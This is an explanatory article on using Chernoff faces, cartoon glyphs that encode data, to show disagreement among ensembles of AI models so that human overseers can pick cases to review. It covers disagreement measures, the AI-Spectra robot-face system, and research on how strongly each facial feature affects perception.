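# Chernoff faces as a display of disagreement among AI models

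## What Chernoff faces are and why model disagreement matters to overseers

A Chernoff face is a cartoon face that displays a row of numbers. Each feature, such as the curve of the mouth or the size of the eyes, represents one number, so rows with similar numbers produce similar faces. The American statistician Herman Chernoff published the method in 1973. Analysts in political science, geology and marketing used it to compare many data points at once, according to *Remembering Herman Chernoff (1923–2026)* (2026), by Stanford's Department of Statistics.

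AI-Spectra, a 2024 system, draws Chernoff faces for AI models so that a person can compare several models that do the same job. Such a display is worth having only if disagreement among the models gives their supervisor useful information and people can see that disagreement in the faces.

### Why models with the same task disagree

An ensemble is a set of AI models, called members, that receive the same task and whose outputs are compared or combined. A case is one input for which every member gives an output, such as an X-ray or a paragraph of text to be labeled. Disagreement is how much the members' outputs differ on one case, by some stated measure. The simplest measure is a count of votes.

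Models built for the same job can differ because training usually doesn't single out one model. It adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the outputs fit a set of examples, and many settings of the weights usually fit about equally well. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, uses the standard term, underspecification, for the fact that one training procedure can yield many distinct models that look alike in validation (a check on held-back data similar to the training data) but behave differently in deployment. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) lists the choice of dataset, the way developers clean and prepare it, and the training run itself as sources of these differences.

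Differences between models often show up on unfamiliar inputs. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* gives the example of a model that has learned to recognise handwritten digits and is then shown a picture of a shoe. It can only answer with a digit, so it picks one, perhaps with complete confidence. Training generally doesn't constrain what a model does on inputs so far from its examples, so ensemble members that started from different random weights tend to settle on different wrong answers. Comparing their answers therefore often reveals a problem that a single model's answer would not.

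Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how much the random start can matter on ordinary inputs, using medical images. For each of 20 combinations of image type and model design, they trained 50 copies that were identical except for the random starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests could not distinguish all but two of the 1,000 copies from the best one in their group. The copies failed to agree unanimously on 1.2% of the cases in one combination (blood cell images) and on 50% in another (breast ultrasound). The 50% figure sounds worse than it is, because one copy out of 50 that disagrees is enough to break unanimity. Still, for some of those patients, the diagnosis would depend on which copy the hospital installed.

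### What a split is worth to an overseer

An overseer is a person who reviews model outputs and can accept, reject or escalate them. Overseers rarely have time to check everything, and disagreement among the models is an easily obtained hint about where to look.

*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) gives figures on how well disagreement among models predicts a mismatch with human labels. Three language models, from Alibaba, Google and Nvidia, labelled comments from scientific peer reviews by whether each comment checks a paper's claims or judges its value. Five people labelled the same 470 comments. When the three models were unanimous, their label matched the most common human label 95.8% of the time. The match rate fell to 56.5% when the models disagreed.

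The overall match was 90.0%, so these percentages imply roughly 400 unanimous comments and 70 split ones. An overseer who read only the split comments, about 15% of the total, would find about 30 of the 47 labels that differ from the human reference. The overseer would miss the other 17 or so because the models agreed on those comments and nothing would prompt a second look.

The human labels are also imperfect. All five people agreed on only 352 of the 470 comments. The models matched the human reference 96.6% of the time on those comments, but only 70.3% of the time on the other 118. Some splits among models therefore probably mark comments that are hard for anyone to classify. A person should still review these comments, but may find ambiguity rather than a mistake.

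When several models make the same mistake, they agree, so no display of disagreement can reveal this shared error, however well people read it. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that their copies consistently misclassified without disagreeing. Language models from different companies can also share errors, because they may have learned from much the same text. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) notes that shared training data can produce correlated errors in its own pair of models, so their agreement may overstate reliability. The study queues the pair's disagreements for human checking and makes no claim about whether the remaining cases are correct, which seems the right approach.

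### Chernoff's method

Chernoff was working on cluster analysis, the sorting of data into natural groups, and wanted to look at his data before choosing a technique. Two variables fit on an ordinary graph, but three are awkward and a dozen are unworkable. One solution is to represent each row of data with a glyph, a small drawing whose visible parts each encode one variable. A Chernoff face is a glyph drawn as a cartoon face. Its adjustable parts are called features, and the choice of which variable controls which feature is called the mapping.

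The original face has 18 features, so it can show up to 18 variables. The features include the length of the nose, the width, height and curvature of the mouth, the slant and spacing of the eyes, the position of the pupils, and several numbers for the outline of the head. If the data have fewer variables, constants fill the remaining inputs to the drawing program. For example, a row of 12 variables needs six constants (Chernoff, 2011, *Chernoff Faces*).

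Chernoff's 1973 paper describes two uses for the faces in its opening pages, which Reid (2018) reproduces in *Statistical Visualization*. One was to group similar faces. Chernoff printed a face for each of 87 fossil shells from Jamaica, using six measurements per shell. Three groups stood out at once. He conceded that the printing order helped, because he had arranged the faces by three clusters that an analytic technique had already found. So he shuffled copies, removed the sequence numbers and asked people to sort them by eye. They found the same three groups, on several occasions with one or two discrepancies.

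People were inconsistent when they tried to divide the largest group, which had 40 faces. Chernoff then redrew those faces, stretching the range of each feature to fit the narrower range of the data, and he and a colleague each sorted the new set. Both put specimens 1, 2, 3, 9, 22 and 29 together, but their other groups only partly matched. This evidence is informal, and the paper's opening account does not give the number of sorters. The results do suggest that people can notice large differences among faces at a glance, while their ability to notice small ones depends on how the designer scales the drawing.

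The other use was to find where a series changes. The data were 12 mineral measurements at each of 53 equally spaced points along a 4,500-foot rock core from a Colorado mountainside. The investigator looks along the row of 53 faces for places where they change noticeably.

Both uses rest on the belief that people recognise faces easily and notice even small changes in them. Researchers in artificial intelligence were reducing faces to numbers so that machines could tell them apart. Chernoff enjoyed the irony of having a machine turn numbers into faces instead, "leaving the intelligence to the humans, who are still more flexible and clever".

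The belief is plausible, but it does not by itself favour cartoon faces over other glyphs. Morris, Ebert and Rheingans, in *An Experimental Analysis of the Effectiveness of Features in Chernoff Faces*, argue that people may recognise faces by the same process as other objects, in which case other objects would display data equally well. Skill with real faces may also not carry over to line drawings, which experiments would need to test.

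### From one row to one face

The arithmetic is simple. The program first rescales each variable to run from 0 to 1, so that the smallest value in the data becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

rescaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

*Graphical representation of multivariate data using Chernoff faces* (Raciborski, 2009) applies this to eight variables for 22 American electricity companies, using a later version of the face that has hair. The row for Boston Edison in 1975 works out as follows.

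| Variable | Boston Edison | Range over the 22 companies | Rescaled | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (kWh use per year) | 5,088 | 3,300 to 17,441 | 0.13 | Mouth curvature |
| Growth in peak demand (%) | 2.2 | −2.2 to 9.2 | 0.39 | Eye size |
| Annual load factor | 57.9 | 49.8 to 67.6 | 0.46 | Eye angle |
| Fuel cost (cents per kWh) | 1.56 | 0.31 to 2.12 | 0.69 | Nose line |
| Cost per kW of capacity | 202 | 96 to 252 | 0.68 | Eyebrow density |
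| Nuclear share (%) | 25.3 | 0 to 50.2 | 0.50 | Face line |
| Fixed-charge coverage ratio | 0.89 | 0.75 to 1.49 | 0.19 | Hair darkness |
| Rate of return on capital | 10.3 | 6.4 to 15.4 | 0.43 | Slant of hair shading |

Features without a variable stay at 0.5. Each fraction must then become a measurement on the drawing. The statistics program Survo, which draws Chernoff's original 18 features, scales each fraction linearly between the feature's lowest and highest settings. Mouth curvature runs from −4 to 4, so a rescaled value of 0.13 would give about −3. Eye size runs from 0.1 to 0.2, so 0.39 would give 0.139.

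The mouth shows sales, and low values turn it down. Boston Edison had the second-lowest sales of the 22 companies, so its face frowns, and a reader might think the company is in trouble. If the designer had used the mouth to show fuel cost instead, the face would smile because the company's fuel was expensive.

Rescaling also makes each face depend on the other rows in the set. Raciborski shows this with weekly Google searches for the word "flu", reversed so that a high number is good news. The figure for one week in December 2004 was 78.58 out of 100. It was the lowest of seven similar weeks, so it rescaled to 0, the saddest possible face. When a week with a value of 2.83 was added, the same 78.58 rescaled to about 0.9, which gave a broad smile. Fixing the limits in advance, here at 0 and 100, prevents this. An ensemble needs the same precaution. If the program takes its minimum and maximum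 from the members' outputs on each case, it will stretch trivial differences across the whole range, and members that nearly agree will look as varied as members that strongly disagree.

### Equal numbers, unequal features

Even with fixed limits, which give each variable the full range of its feature, viewers do not weigh all features equally. A feature's perceptual weight, which psychologists also call salience, is how strongly a given change in it affects how different two faces look. In the similarity ratings that De Soete and De Corte collected for *On the Perceptual Salience of Features of Chernoff Faces*, the curvature of the mouth had the largest effect of 15 features, while the height of the eyebrows had little.

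Suppose two models in an ensemble give the same output on every variable but one, where they differ by half the range. Their faces look plainly different if that variable is mapped to the mouth, but an overseer may take them for the same face if it is mapped to eyebrow height. The mapping can therefore determine whether an overseer notices the disagreement. Eight variables can be mapped to 20 features (Chernoff's 18 and two that a later author added) in about five billion ways, and De Soete and De Corte note that designers usually pick one at random.

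### Three things an overseer might want to know

How much harm unequal feature weights do depends on what the overseer is trying to find out. One task is to judge how large the disagreement is, in order to decide whether a case can pass or needs review. This requires a quick impression of how much a whole group of faces varies, and the overseer doesn't need to know which member differs or why. Unequal weights can distort that impression, making the disagreement look too large when members differ on a heavily weighted feature and too small when they differ on a lightly weighted one.

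An overseer may also want to find which model dissents, either to examine its reasoning or to check it for a fault. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) measured how much each language model in an ensemble differed from the rest, over roughly 400 to 450 runs each. Ministral 14B had the highest average, 0.118, and Gemma 4 31B was among the lower ones at 0.085, while each model's own score varied by 0.010 to 0.018 (one standard deviation). These gaps are too narrow for long-run averages to identify one model as the permanent dissenter. The overseer therefore has to search the faces again in each case, and may miss a dissenter whose difference falls on a faint feature.

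The overseer may also need to see which variable the models disagree on, because that determines what to check. In Na and Kim's main run, three models labeled 17,654 review comments. They agreed unanimously on the basic type of 88.4% of the comments, but voting left at least one finer attribute unresolved in 1,115 of them. A reviewer who opens such a comment would want to know that the type is secure but the attribute is in doubt. Chernoff's sorters only had to judge whether whole faces looked alike, whereas this task requires the viewer to pick out the one feature that has changed and recall which variable controls it.

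## How the disagreement of several models is put into faces

The designer must choose a numerical measure of disagreement for the program to draw. Several exist, and the choice can change which cases appear most divided. The designer must also decide whether each face represents a model or a case. Both choices affect what an overseer can see.

### Measures of disagreement

Pairwise disagreement is a simple measure that uses only the label each model chooses. It is the share of pairs whose labels differ. Five models form 10 pairs. If three of them label an X-ray as normal and two label it as abnormal, each of the three differs from each of the two, so 3 × 2 = 6 pairs disagree and the score is 0.6.

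Vote entropy measures how hard it would be to guess the label of a randomly picked member:

vote entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of members that chose a given label, and the sum runs over every label with at least one vote. A unanimous vote scores 0 bits, and an even split between two labels scores 1 bit. The 3–2 vote scores −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits, almost as much as an even split.

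| Vote of five members | Pairs that disagree | Vote entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 4 of 10 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 6 of 10 | 0.97 |
| 3–1–1 | 7 of 10 | 1.37 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 10 of 10 | 2.32 |

Both measures rank these votes the same way but space them differently. Going from a 3–2 split to a 3–1–1 split raises pairwise disagreement by 17% and vote entropy by 41%. The spacing matters because the viewer of a face sees only how far the mouth bends.

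The upper limit of entropy also grows with the number of possible labels. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), which compares eight image classifiers, therefore uses a version that runs from 0 to 1. *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) uses the usual method on the votes of people who label video clips. It divides the entropy by log K, where K is the number of possible labels. The 3–2 vote then scores 0.97 with two possible labels but only 0.29 with ten, so the same vote would move the mouth almost all the way on one task and less than a third of the way on the other. With ten labels, an ensemble of five could never score above 0.70, because its members can choose at most five different labels. A designer who wants to use the feature's whole range should instead divide by the largest entropy that the ensemble can reach.

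Votes discard the confidence behind each label. Most classifiers give a score, such as a probability of 0.8 that the X-ray is abnormal, and the variance of the scores measures how widely they scatter:

variance = average of (score − mean score)²

Suppose five members give scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and any score above 0.5 counts as a vote for "abnormal". The vote is 3–2 and the variance is 0.068. Scores of 0.55, 0.53, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.47 also produce a 3–2 vote, but their variance is only 0.0009. In the second case all five members rate the X-ray as borderline, so counting votes makes tiny differences in score look like strong disagreement.

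When there are many labels, each member gives a whole list of probabilities. A common measure averages the members' lists, takes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the members' own entropies:

disagreement = entropy of the mean prediction − mean entropy of the predictions

When two members answer a yes-or-no question, one might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The mean is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is the remaining 0.53 bits. If both members give 0.5, the mean still has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each member's prediction, and the disagreement is 0.

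This difference is called mutual information, and researchers use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the doubt that better data or better models could remove. The average of the members' individual entropies estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the case itself. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) notes that the distinction matters for decisions because more data will not reduce the aleatoric part. The distinction also matters to an overseer, since members at 0.9 and 0.1 can't both be well calibrated on such cases and one of them may deserve a check, while two members at 0.5 suggest that the case is simply hard. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same formula to a single network run many times with different neurons switched off at random, so even one model can supply something like a set of votes.

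Other measures compare the members two at a time. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is 0 when all members agree and grows as they diverge. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that half of this average is one term of the mutual information, and in many cases the dominant one. But the divergence is infinite when one member gives zero probability to a label that another member considers possible. A face needs a bounded measure, because its mouth can bend only so far. One such measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both members with their average and stays between 0 and 1 bit for any pair. For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, it is the same 0.53 bits.

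### One face per member, or one face per case

When each member has its own face, the features show that member's outputs, and the viewer has to compare faces to see disagreement. Suppose mouth curvature shows the probability of "yes" on Survo's scale from −4 to 4. A member at 0.9 gets a curvature of 3.2, a broad smile, and a member at 0.1 gets −3.2, a deep frown. Two members at 0.5 both get straight mouths. The overseer can see which member dissents and in which direction, and can tell a divided pair from an undecided one.

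When each case has one face, the program first calculates a disagreement score and then shows it as a facial feature. If the mouth shows the entropy difference on a fixed scale from 0 to 1 bit, the members at 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.53, which gives a curvature of about 0.25, an almost straight mouth. The members at 0.5 score 0 and get −4, the deepest frown, although they agree completely. A designer would probably reverse the scale so that agreement produces a smile, but the mouth for the divided case would still be almost straight.

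Drawing one face per case takes much less space than drawing one per member, since a thousand cases with five members need 1,000 faces instead of 5,000. It also lets the designer put the disagreement score on the feature viewers notice most, whereas with one face per member the disagreement appears on whichever features the members differ on. However, a 3–2 vote produces the same face whichever two members are in the minority, so an overseer can judge how large the split is but not which members dissented.

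A printed number would do for a single disagreement score, so drawing one face per case makes sense only if the face shows several scores together, perhaps vote entropy with the mouth and variance with the eyes. An overseer could then tell a 3–2 vote among confident models from a 3–2 vote among models whose predicted probabilities are all near 0.5.

### Model multiplicity and AI-Spectra

*AI-Spectra* (Eerlings, Vanbrabant and colleagues, 2024) gives each model in a group its own face, but most of the facial features describe how developers built and trained the model rather than what it predicts. The paper starts from model multiplicity, which means that several models can do a task about equally well but work differently inside. A group of such models is called a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

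Developers usually keep the most accurate model and drop the others. The group behind AI-Spectra, at Hasselt University in Belgium, would rather keep them all. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems*, Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues call this an approach of "many simultaneous expert advisors". They hope it will stop users from trusting a single model too much or too little, but concede that contradictory answers can confuse users and erode trust, and that running many models costs more and slows responses.

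The system trains many models, filters out the weak ones, draws a robot for each remaining model, and stacks the robots by prediction.

The demonstration trains small neural networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images. A program picks a random combination of settings for each network. Some settings shift, rotate or invert the training images, or change their contrast. Others determine how many typical digits and how many outliers the network receives, where outliers are unusual examples of each digit flagged by another algorithm. Other settings change the training procedure or the network itself, which has one to three hidden layers of 128 neurons. If a combination makes no sense, for instance because it leaves no training data, the program picks again.

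**Filtering.** Each network labels a set of test digits, and the process removes the networks that perform poorly. *Many Minds, One Decision* (Eerlings, 2024), a master's thesis that preceded the robot faces, describes an early version of this step. Eerlings trained 500 networks and tested them on 100 new handwritten digits. A prediction counted only if the network's confidence in its top label was at least 0.1 higher than its confidence in any other label. Of the 500 networks, 104 missed this margin on every digit, and 79 met it on every digit.

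Eerlings then searched for networks that were confidently right on the same digits. Eerlings found 27 pairs and two groups of three that shared at least 70 of the 100 digits, but no pair that shared 80. When Eerlings lowered the threshold to 60, the largest groups had six networks. This filter affects how much disagreement the display can show. Keeping networks that are close to guessing would exaggerate every disagreement, while requiring success on the same digits selects networks that already tend to agree.

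**Drawing.** Each remaining network becomes a "Chernoff Bot", a robot version of a Chernoff face. The designers chose a robot because it can have features that a human face can't, such as a variable number of eyes. These are the mappings:

| Setting of the network | Values | Feature of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outliers in the training data | 0 to 100% | Curvature of the antenna |
| Share of typical digits | 0 to 100% | Straightness of the antenna |
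| Hidden layers | 1, 2 or 3 | Number of eyes |
| Dropout (neurons randomly switched off in training) | Yes or no | Holes in the body |
| Activation function (the formula each neuron applies) | Ten types | Colour of the antenna |
| Batch size (images per training step) | 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 | 0 to 4 lines in the teeth |
| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights) | Eight types | Not shown |
| Use of a validation set | Yes or no | Checkmark badge |
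| Horizontal shift of the images | −2 to 2 pixels | Horizontal position of the pupils |
| Vertical shift of the images | −2 to 2 pixels | Vertical position of the pupils |
| Rotation of the images | −20° to 20° | Rotation of the mouth |
| Contrast of the images | Factor of 0.2 to 1.8 | Contrast of the ear-piece |
| Share of colour-inverted images | 0 to 100% | Colour inversion of eye and pupil |

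The robots have no feature for the optimizer because it made a negligible difference to the classifiers. Their cheeks are red when the network's confidence is low, which brings the total to 13 visible variables.

Several of these mappings are easy to remember because the feature imitates the setting. For example, a network trained on rotated digits has a rotated mouth. Others look harder to use. The antenna shows three variables, and two of them, curvature and straightness, sound like opposite ends of one scale, although the two shares vary separately. Its colours have names such as "Burning Orange" and "Forceful Orange", which a viewer could easily mix up.

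The dashboard shows the ten possible digits along the bottom and stacks each robot above the digit that its network predicted. The stacks form a bar chart, with the height of each bar showing how many networks voted for that digit.

### A normal 3 and an inverted 3

Eerlings and colleagues demonstrate the display with an image of a white 3 on black and the same image with its colours inverted. For the normal image, every network predicts 3 and the robots form a single bar. For the inverted image, the same networks' predictions are spread over several labels.

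An overseer viewing the second chart knows the image is inverted and can look for the robot whose eyes show the most training on inverted images. That network predicts 1, but its red cheeks show low confidence. A group of more confident networks predicts 3. Another confident network predicts 8, but its eyes show almost no training on inverted images, so its confidence is weaker evidence here. The overseer would probably settle on 3, which is correct.

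In this example, the bar heights alone are enough to calculate pairwise disagreement or vote entropy, and plain dots in place of the robots would show the size of the split equally well. The faces add information about how each dissenting model came about. This information gives a good reason to discount the 8, but it can also mislead, because the network with the most relevant training is wrong. Readers need the cheeks to correct the first impression that this network is the one to trust.

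In the normal 3 case, the networks all agree, yet their robots differ because the robots depict training settings. Only the cheeks depend on the image the networks have just read, and the other 12 features stay the same from case to case. A viewer used to ordinary Chernoff faces, where different faces mean different data, may therefore mistake differences between the models for disagreement in their answers.

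Constant features do let an overseer learn to recognise a particular robot and notice if it is often in the minority. The variety in a unanimous bar is also informative, because agreement among differently trained networks is better evidence than agreement among near-copies, though all of them may still share an error. Models can also agree for different reasons, which *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) studies across repeated training runs. None of the output measures above would detect such a difference, and a robot would show it only if one of the 12 settings happened to cause it.

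### Whether the robots explain a split

The display encourages the overseer to connect a network's answer with its training, and the thesis gives some support for that connection. Eerlings measured how far apart the settings of two networks were, on a scale with a maximum of 97.6. The median distance was 24.7 for pairs that were right together on at least 60% of the digits and 21.1 for pairs that were right together on at least 70%. Networks that behave alike therefore seem to have somewhat similar training. However, Eerlings compares these distances with the maximum rather than with the distance between two randomly chosen networks, so it is hard to say how strong the link is.

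Disagreement on a single image is harder to explain. The thesis examines how three networks from one Rashomon set classify an inverted 5. The first gives 5 a slightly higher probability than 8, the second splits its probability between the two but gives 8 more, and the third gives 5 a high probability. All three were trained on nearly the same share of inverted images, so the most obvious explanation, a difference in that share, does not account for the disagreement. The third network's training digits had much lower contrast and were shifted left and rotated right, while those of the other two had higher contrast and were shifted right and rotated left.

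Eerlings suggests that these differences could explain the confidence gap, but the three networks also differ in number of layers, batch size, optimizer and other settings. With three networks and at least eight differences, any of the differences might be responsible. An overseer who compares robots has the same problem and will tend to credit whichever difference is easiest to see.

Software can do part of this work by calculation. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* divides the disagreement between families of similar architectures by the disagreement within a family. A ratio above 1 indicates that the split mostly follows the architecture. *Adapting Multiverse Analysis for Prediction* (2026) presents a dashboard, without faces, that shows how one person's predicted outcome changes with the choices made in building the model. A regression tree, which repeatedly divides data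 by the most informative variable, then identifies the choices that drive the variation. The paper's case study is about predicting reoffending, where it matters a great deal whether a person's score depends on an arbitrary technical choice. Faces could still be useful for displaying the few settings that such an analysis picks out.

### What the demonstration tested

The experiments that Eerlings and colleagues describe as validation consisted of training many MNIST networks and displaying their predictions. They show that the pipeline runs and that its networks can disagree. The paper includes no user study, so it provides no evidence that people read the robots correctly or make better decisions with them. The thesis lists the same gap as a limitation of its own work.

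No later test seems to have filled this gap. The Hasselt University publication lists of the system's two lead designers, *EERLINGS, Gilles* and *VANBRABANT, Sebe*, include 2025 work on explaining AI through conversation, but no title that suggests a user study of the robots. The university's page for the *Group of Kris Luyten* lists "appropriate trust levels" as the aim of Eerlings's research on multiple models, but includes no results.

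MNIST is also an easy setting. Anyone can see that the image is a 3, so the overseer can check the ensemble without help, which is rarely possible with a tumour or a credit application. These networks are small, and a stronger ensemble might produce fewer splits like the one over the inverted 3. Lockfisch and colleagues found that medical models with more capacity disagree less because they are more accurate.

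It is not known how strongly most of the robot's features affect what viewers perceive. Only one feature in the table, the position of the pupils, has a clear counterpart among Chernoff's original 18, so results for human-looking cartoon faces are of little use for judging antennas, ear-pieces or holes in the body. A third eye probably stands out and a fourth line in the teeth probably doesn't, but that is a guess. Features can also interfere with one another. The eyes show the colour inversion and the pupils show the shifts, so a robot with three eyes presumably shows these settings three times, and the same training may look more striking in a deeper network. Without measurements, nobody knows whether the settings that viewers notice first are the ones that matter for the case.

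### From digit readers to language models

This design suits language models less well. The user of a commercial model usually doesn't know its batch size or the make-up of its training data, so there would be no data for most of the robot's features. The user does control the prompt, and changing it can cause as much trouble as changing the model.

*From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) reports that when one fixed model receives the same questions in differently structured prompts, its overall accuracy can stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. In a study of hallucination (false statements generated as fact), Ganesh and two colleagues found inconsistency above 50% on several benchmarks. One model with several prompts isn't strictly an ensemble, but the same measures apply, and a designer could draw one face per prompt, with facial features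 representing the prompt's wording, its examples and their order.

These benchmarks mostly use multiple-choice questions, which provide labels to count. With open-ended questions, two models can write different sentences that mean the same thing. A program can group the answers by meaning and treat each group as a label, but it needs some way to judge whether two answers match. Ganesh warns that the usual judges are language models with their own biases and inconsistencies. Suppose three of five answers recommend a drug, one advises against it, and one advises against it unless other treatments fail. If the judge groups the last two together, the vote is 3–2 and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If it separates them, the vote is 3–1–1 and the entropy is 1.37 bits, so the same five answers would produce a different face.

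## How much each facial feature counts, and how that distorts the disagreement seen

The measure of disagreement determines the numbers that go into the drawing program, but how different the faces look also depends on how strongly each feature affects viewers' perception. Psychologists have ranked the features, mostly by asking people how similar pairs of faces look.

### The Ghent ratings

In 1985, De Soete and De Corte asked 23 first-year students at the University of Ghent to rate the similarity of pairs of Chernoff faces, shown side by side, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 9 (very similar). The right-hand face always had a medium setting on every feature. The left-hand face had either a low or a high setting on each of 15 features.

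Fifteen features with two settings each give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible faces, far too many to rate. De Soete and De Corte drew only 16, following a standard plan in which each feature is high in eight faces and low in the other eight. Within each group of eight, every other feature is high four times and low four times. To find the effect of mouth curvature, one compares the average ratings of the eight faces with high curvature and the eight with low curvature. The effects of the other features cancel out, provided that each feature has the same effect whatever the rest of the face looks like.

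As a check, they built another set of 16 pairs by randomly swapping the features' places in the plan. The students rated everything twice, in about 20 minutes, and the analysis used only the second round.

| Statistically significant effect | Features |
|---|---|
| In both sets | Curvature of the mouth, height of the face, length of the eyes, length of the eyebrows |
| In one set only | Shape of the upper face, length of the nose, width of the mouth, roundness of the eyes, position of the pupils, slant of the eyebrows |
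| In neither set | Shape of the lower face, vertical position of the mouth, separation of the eyes, slant of the eyes, height of the eyebrows |

Because mouth curvature had the largest effect, De Soete and De Corte advise designers to use it for the variable they want to highlight, and to avoid the five features in the bottom row if they can.

### How secure the ranking is

Sixteen average ratings are only enough to estimate one overall mean and 15 effects, not interactions between features. If a smile looks more striking on a tall face than on a short one, the extra effect will be counted toward some other feature. This may be why six features reached significance in only one of the two sets, since swapping the features' places also changes which feature each interaction is counted toward. Chance could also explain some of these results.

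The comparison with a medium face can also hide features that people notice, a problem De Soete and De Corte don't discuss. If eyes slanting steeply up and eyes slanting steeply down look equally different from level eyes, both kinds of face will get equally low similarity ratings. The two averages will then match, and the calculation will give eye slant no effect even if every student noticed it. The method picks up a feature only when one extreme looks further from the medium face than the other does. A large effect is therefore good evidence that people notice a feature, but a small one is weaker evidence that they overlook it.

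Other research supports much of the ranking. *The Face Symbol* (Nelson, 2007) reviewed about 30 years of work on Chernoff faces and found the rankings "quite consistent", even across different face designs. Mouth curvature and eye size mattered most, while mouth position, eye separation and ear position mattered less. Eyebrow angle and density were easy to notice, but eyebrow position was not. Eye slant is not on Nelson's list of weak features, so its place in the bottom row is somewhat doubtful. Most of these studies also had people rate the similarity of pairs of faces, although Morris and colleagues used a search task.

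De Soete and De Corte did not test five of the 20 available features in the Ghent experiment. They held the vertical position of the eyes and two measurements of the outline constant because they expected these to have little influence. They left out the other two, the ears and the width of the nose, which were not part of Chernoff's original face.

A feature's weight also depends on the range the designer gives it. If a designer halved the mouth-curvature range in Survo's *Chernoff's faces*, the same data would bend the mouth half as far, and viewers would presumably give it less weight. The ranking from Ghent therefore holds for the low and high settings De Soete and De Corte chose, and a program with other limits could produce a different ranking.

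One variable can also control several features. Survo's example draws 15 human, ape and fossil specimens from their skull and tooth measurements. Its first variable controls five features, including mouth curvature and face height, while another controls only the slant of the eyes. Two specimens that differ on the first variable will look far less alike than two that differ by the same share of the range on the eye-slant variable.

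### What a random mapping costs

The number of possible mappings follows from simple counting. The first variable can go on any of 20 features, the next on any of the remaining 19, and so on. For k variables, the number of mappings is

20 × 19 × … × (20 − k + 1) = 20! / (20 − k)!

This gives 6,840 mappings for three variables and about 60 trillion for 12. The designer must also decide whether a high value turns each feature up or down, which doubles the total for each variable. For eight variables, this raises the total from about five billion mappings to 1.3 trillion.

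A designer who assigns variables to features at random will often choose a poor mapping. Each variable has a 4 in 20 chance of landing on one of the four features that had a clear effect in both Ghent sets, and a 5 in 20 chance of landing on one of the five that had a clear effect in neither. With eight variables, about two will land on those five weak features on average, and in 60% of random mappings no variable will control the curvature of the mouth.

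In a 1975 experiment, Chernoff and Rizvi measured how much the choice of facial feature for each variable affects people's accuracy. They randomly reshuffled the variables among the features and had viewers use the faces to classify data. They estimated that such a reshuffle may change the error rate by a factor of about 25%. This most naturally means a relative change, so if one mapping leads to 20 mistakes per 100 faces, another might lead to 25. Nelson gives the same figure as a maximum and credits it to a 1982 study by Naveh-Benjamin and Pachella, but it appears in Chernoff and Rizvi's summary.

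An effect of that size is moderate, and it may understate the risk for an overseer. Classes of data often differ on several variables at once, so under almost any mapping, part of the difference is likely to show up in a noticeable feature. But the models in an ensemble may disagree on only one variable, and if the designer has mapped it to a feature that is hard to notice, no other feature will show the disagreement.

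Another experiment in Nelson's review is closer to an overseer's job, because people had to turn a face into an estimate. MacGregor and Slovic (1986) asked participants to judge how long a runner took to finish a marathon from four cues, each shown by one facial feature. Participants tracked and used the cues well when they were on highly noticeable features, but did significantly worse when the same data were on less noticeable ones.

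### A model of perceived spread

A simple model shows how unequal weights distort the disagreement a viewer sees. It treats each face as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, so similar faces lie close together. *Face-Space Models of Face Recognition* (Valentine, 1999) notes that models of this general kind have been very successful at accounting for how people handle simple artificial stimuli, often schematic faces, in the laboratory.

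Give each feature a weight w, with 1 for the strongest. The perceived difference between two faces is then

perceived difference = √ Σ w² × (difference in rescaled value)²

where the sum runs over all the features. For a whole ensemble with one face per member, the corresponding quantity is

perceived spread = √ Σ w² × variance

where the variance is that of the members' rescaled values on each feature. The two formulas fit together. If one picks two members at random, allowing the same member to come up twice, the average of their squared perceived difference is exactly twice the square of the perceived spread. Setting every weight to 1 gives the true spread, which depends only on the models' outputs.

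The weights in this example are invented, because the Ghent study reports which effects were significant but gives no weights for this formula. Mouth curvature has a weight of 1 and eyebrow height a weight of 0.25. Four models read X-rays. The mouth shows the probability of a fracture, and the eyebrows show the probability of a tumour.

On one X-ray, the models agree about the fracture but give probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 for the tumour. The standard deviation is 0.3 and the feature that shows the tumour has a weight of 0.25, so the perceived spread is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. On another X-ray, the models agree about the tumour but give probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 for the fracture. The standard deviation is only 0.1, but the mouth, which shows the fracture, has full weight, so the perceived spread is 0.1. The models therefore look more divided on the second X-ray, although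 they disagree three times as much on the first.

With Survo's settings, the mild split over the fracture produces two slight frowns and two slight smiles, with curvatures of −0.8 and 0.8. The serious split over the tumour varies the eyebrow height between 0.24 and 0.36, while all four mouths stay the same. An overseer with time for only one of these X-rays would probably open the one with the fracture, where the disagreement is milder.

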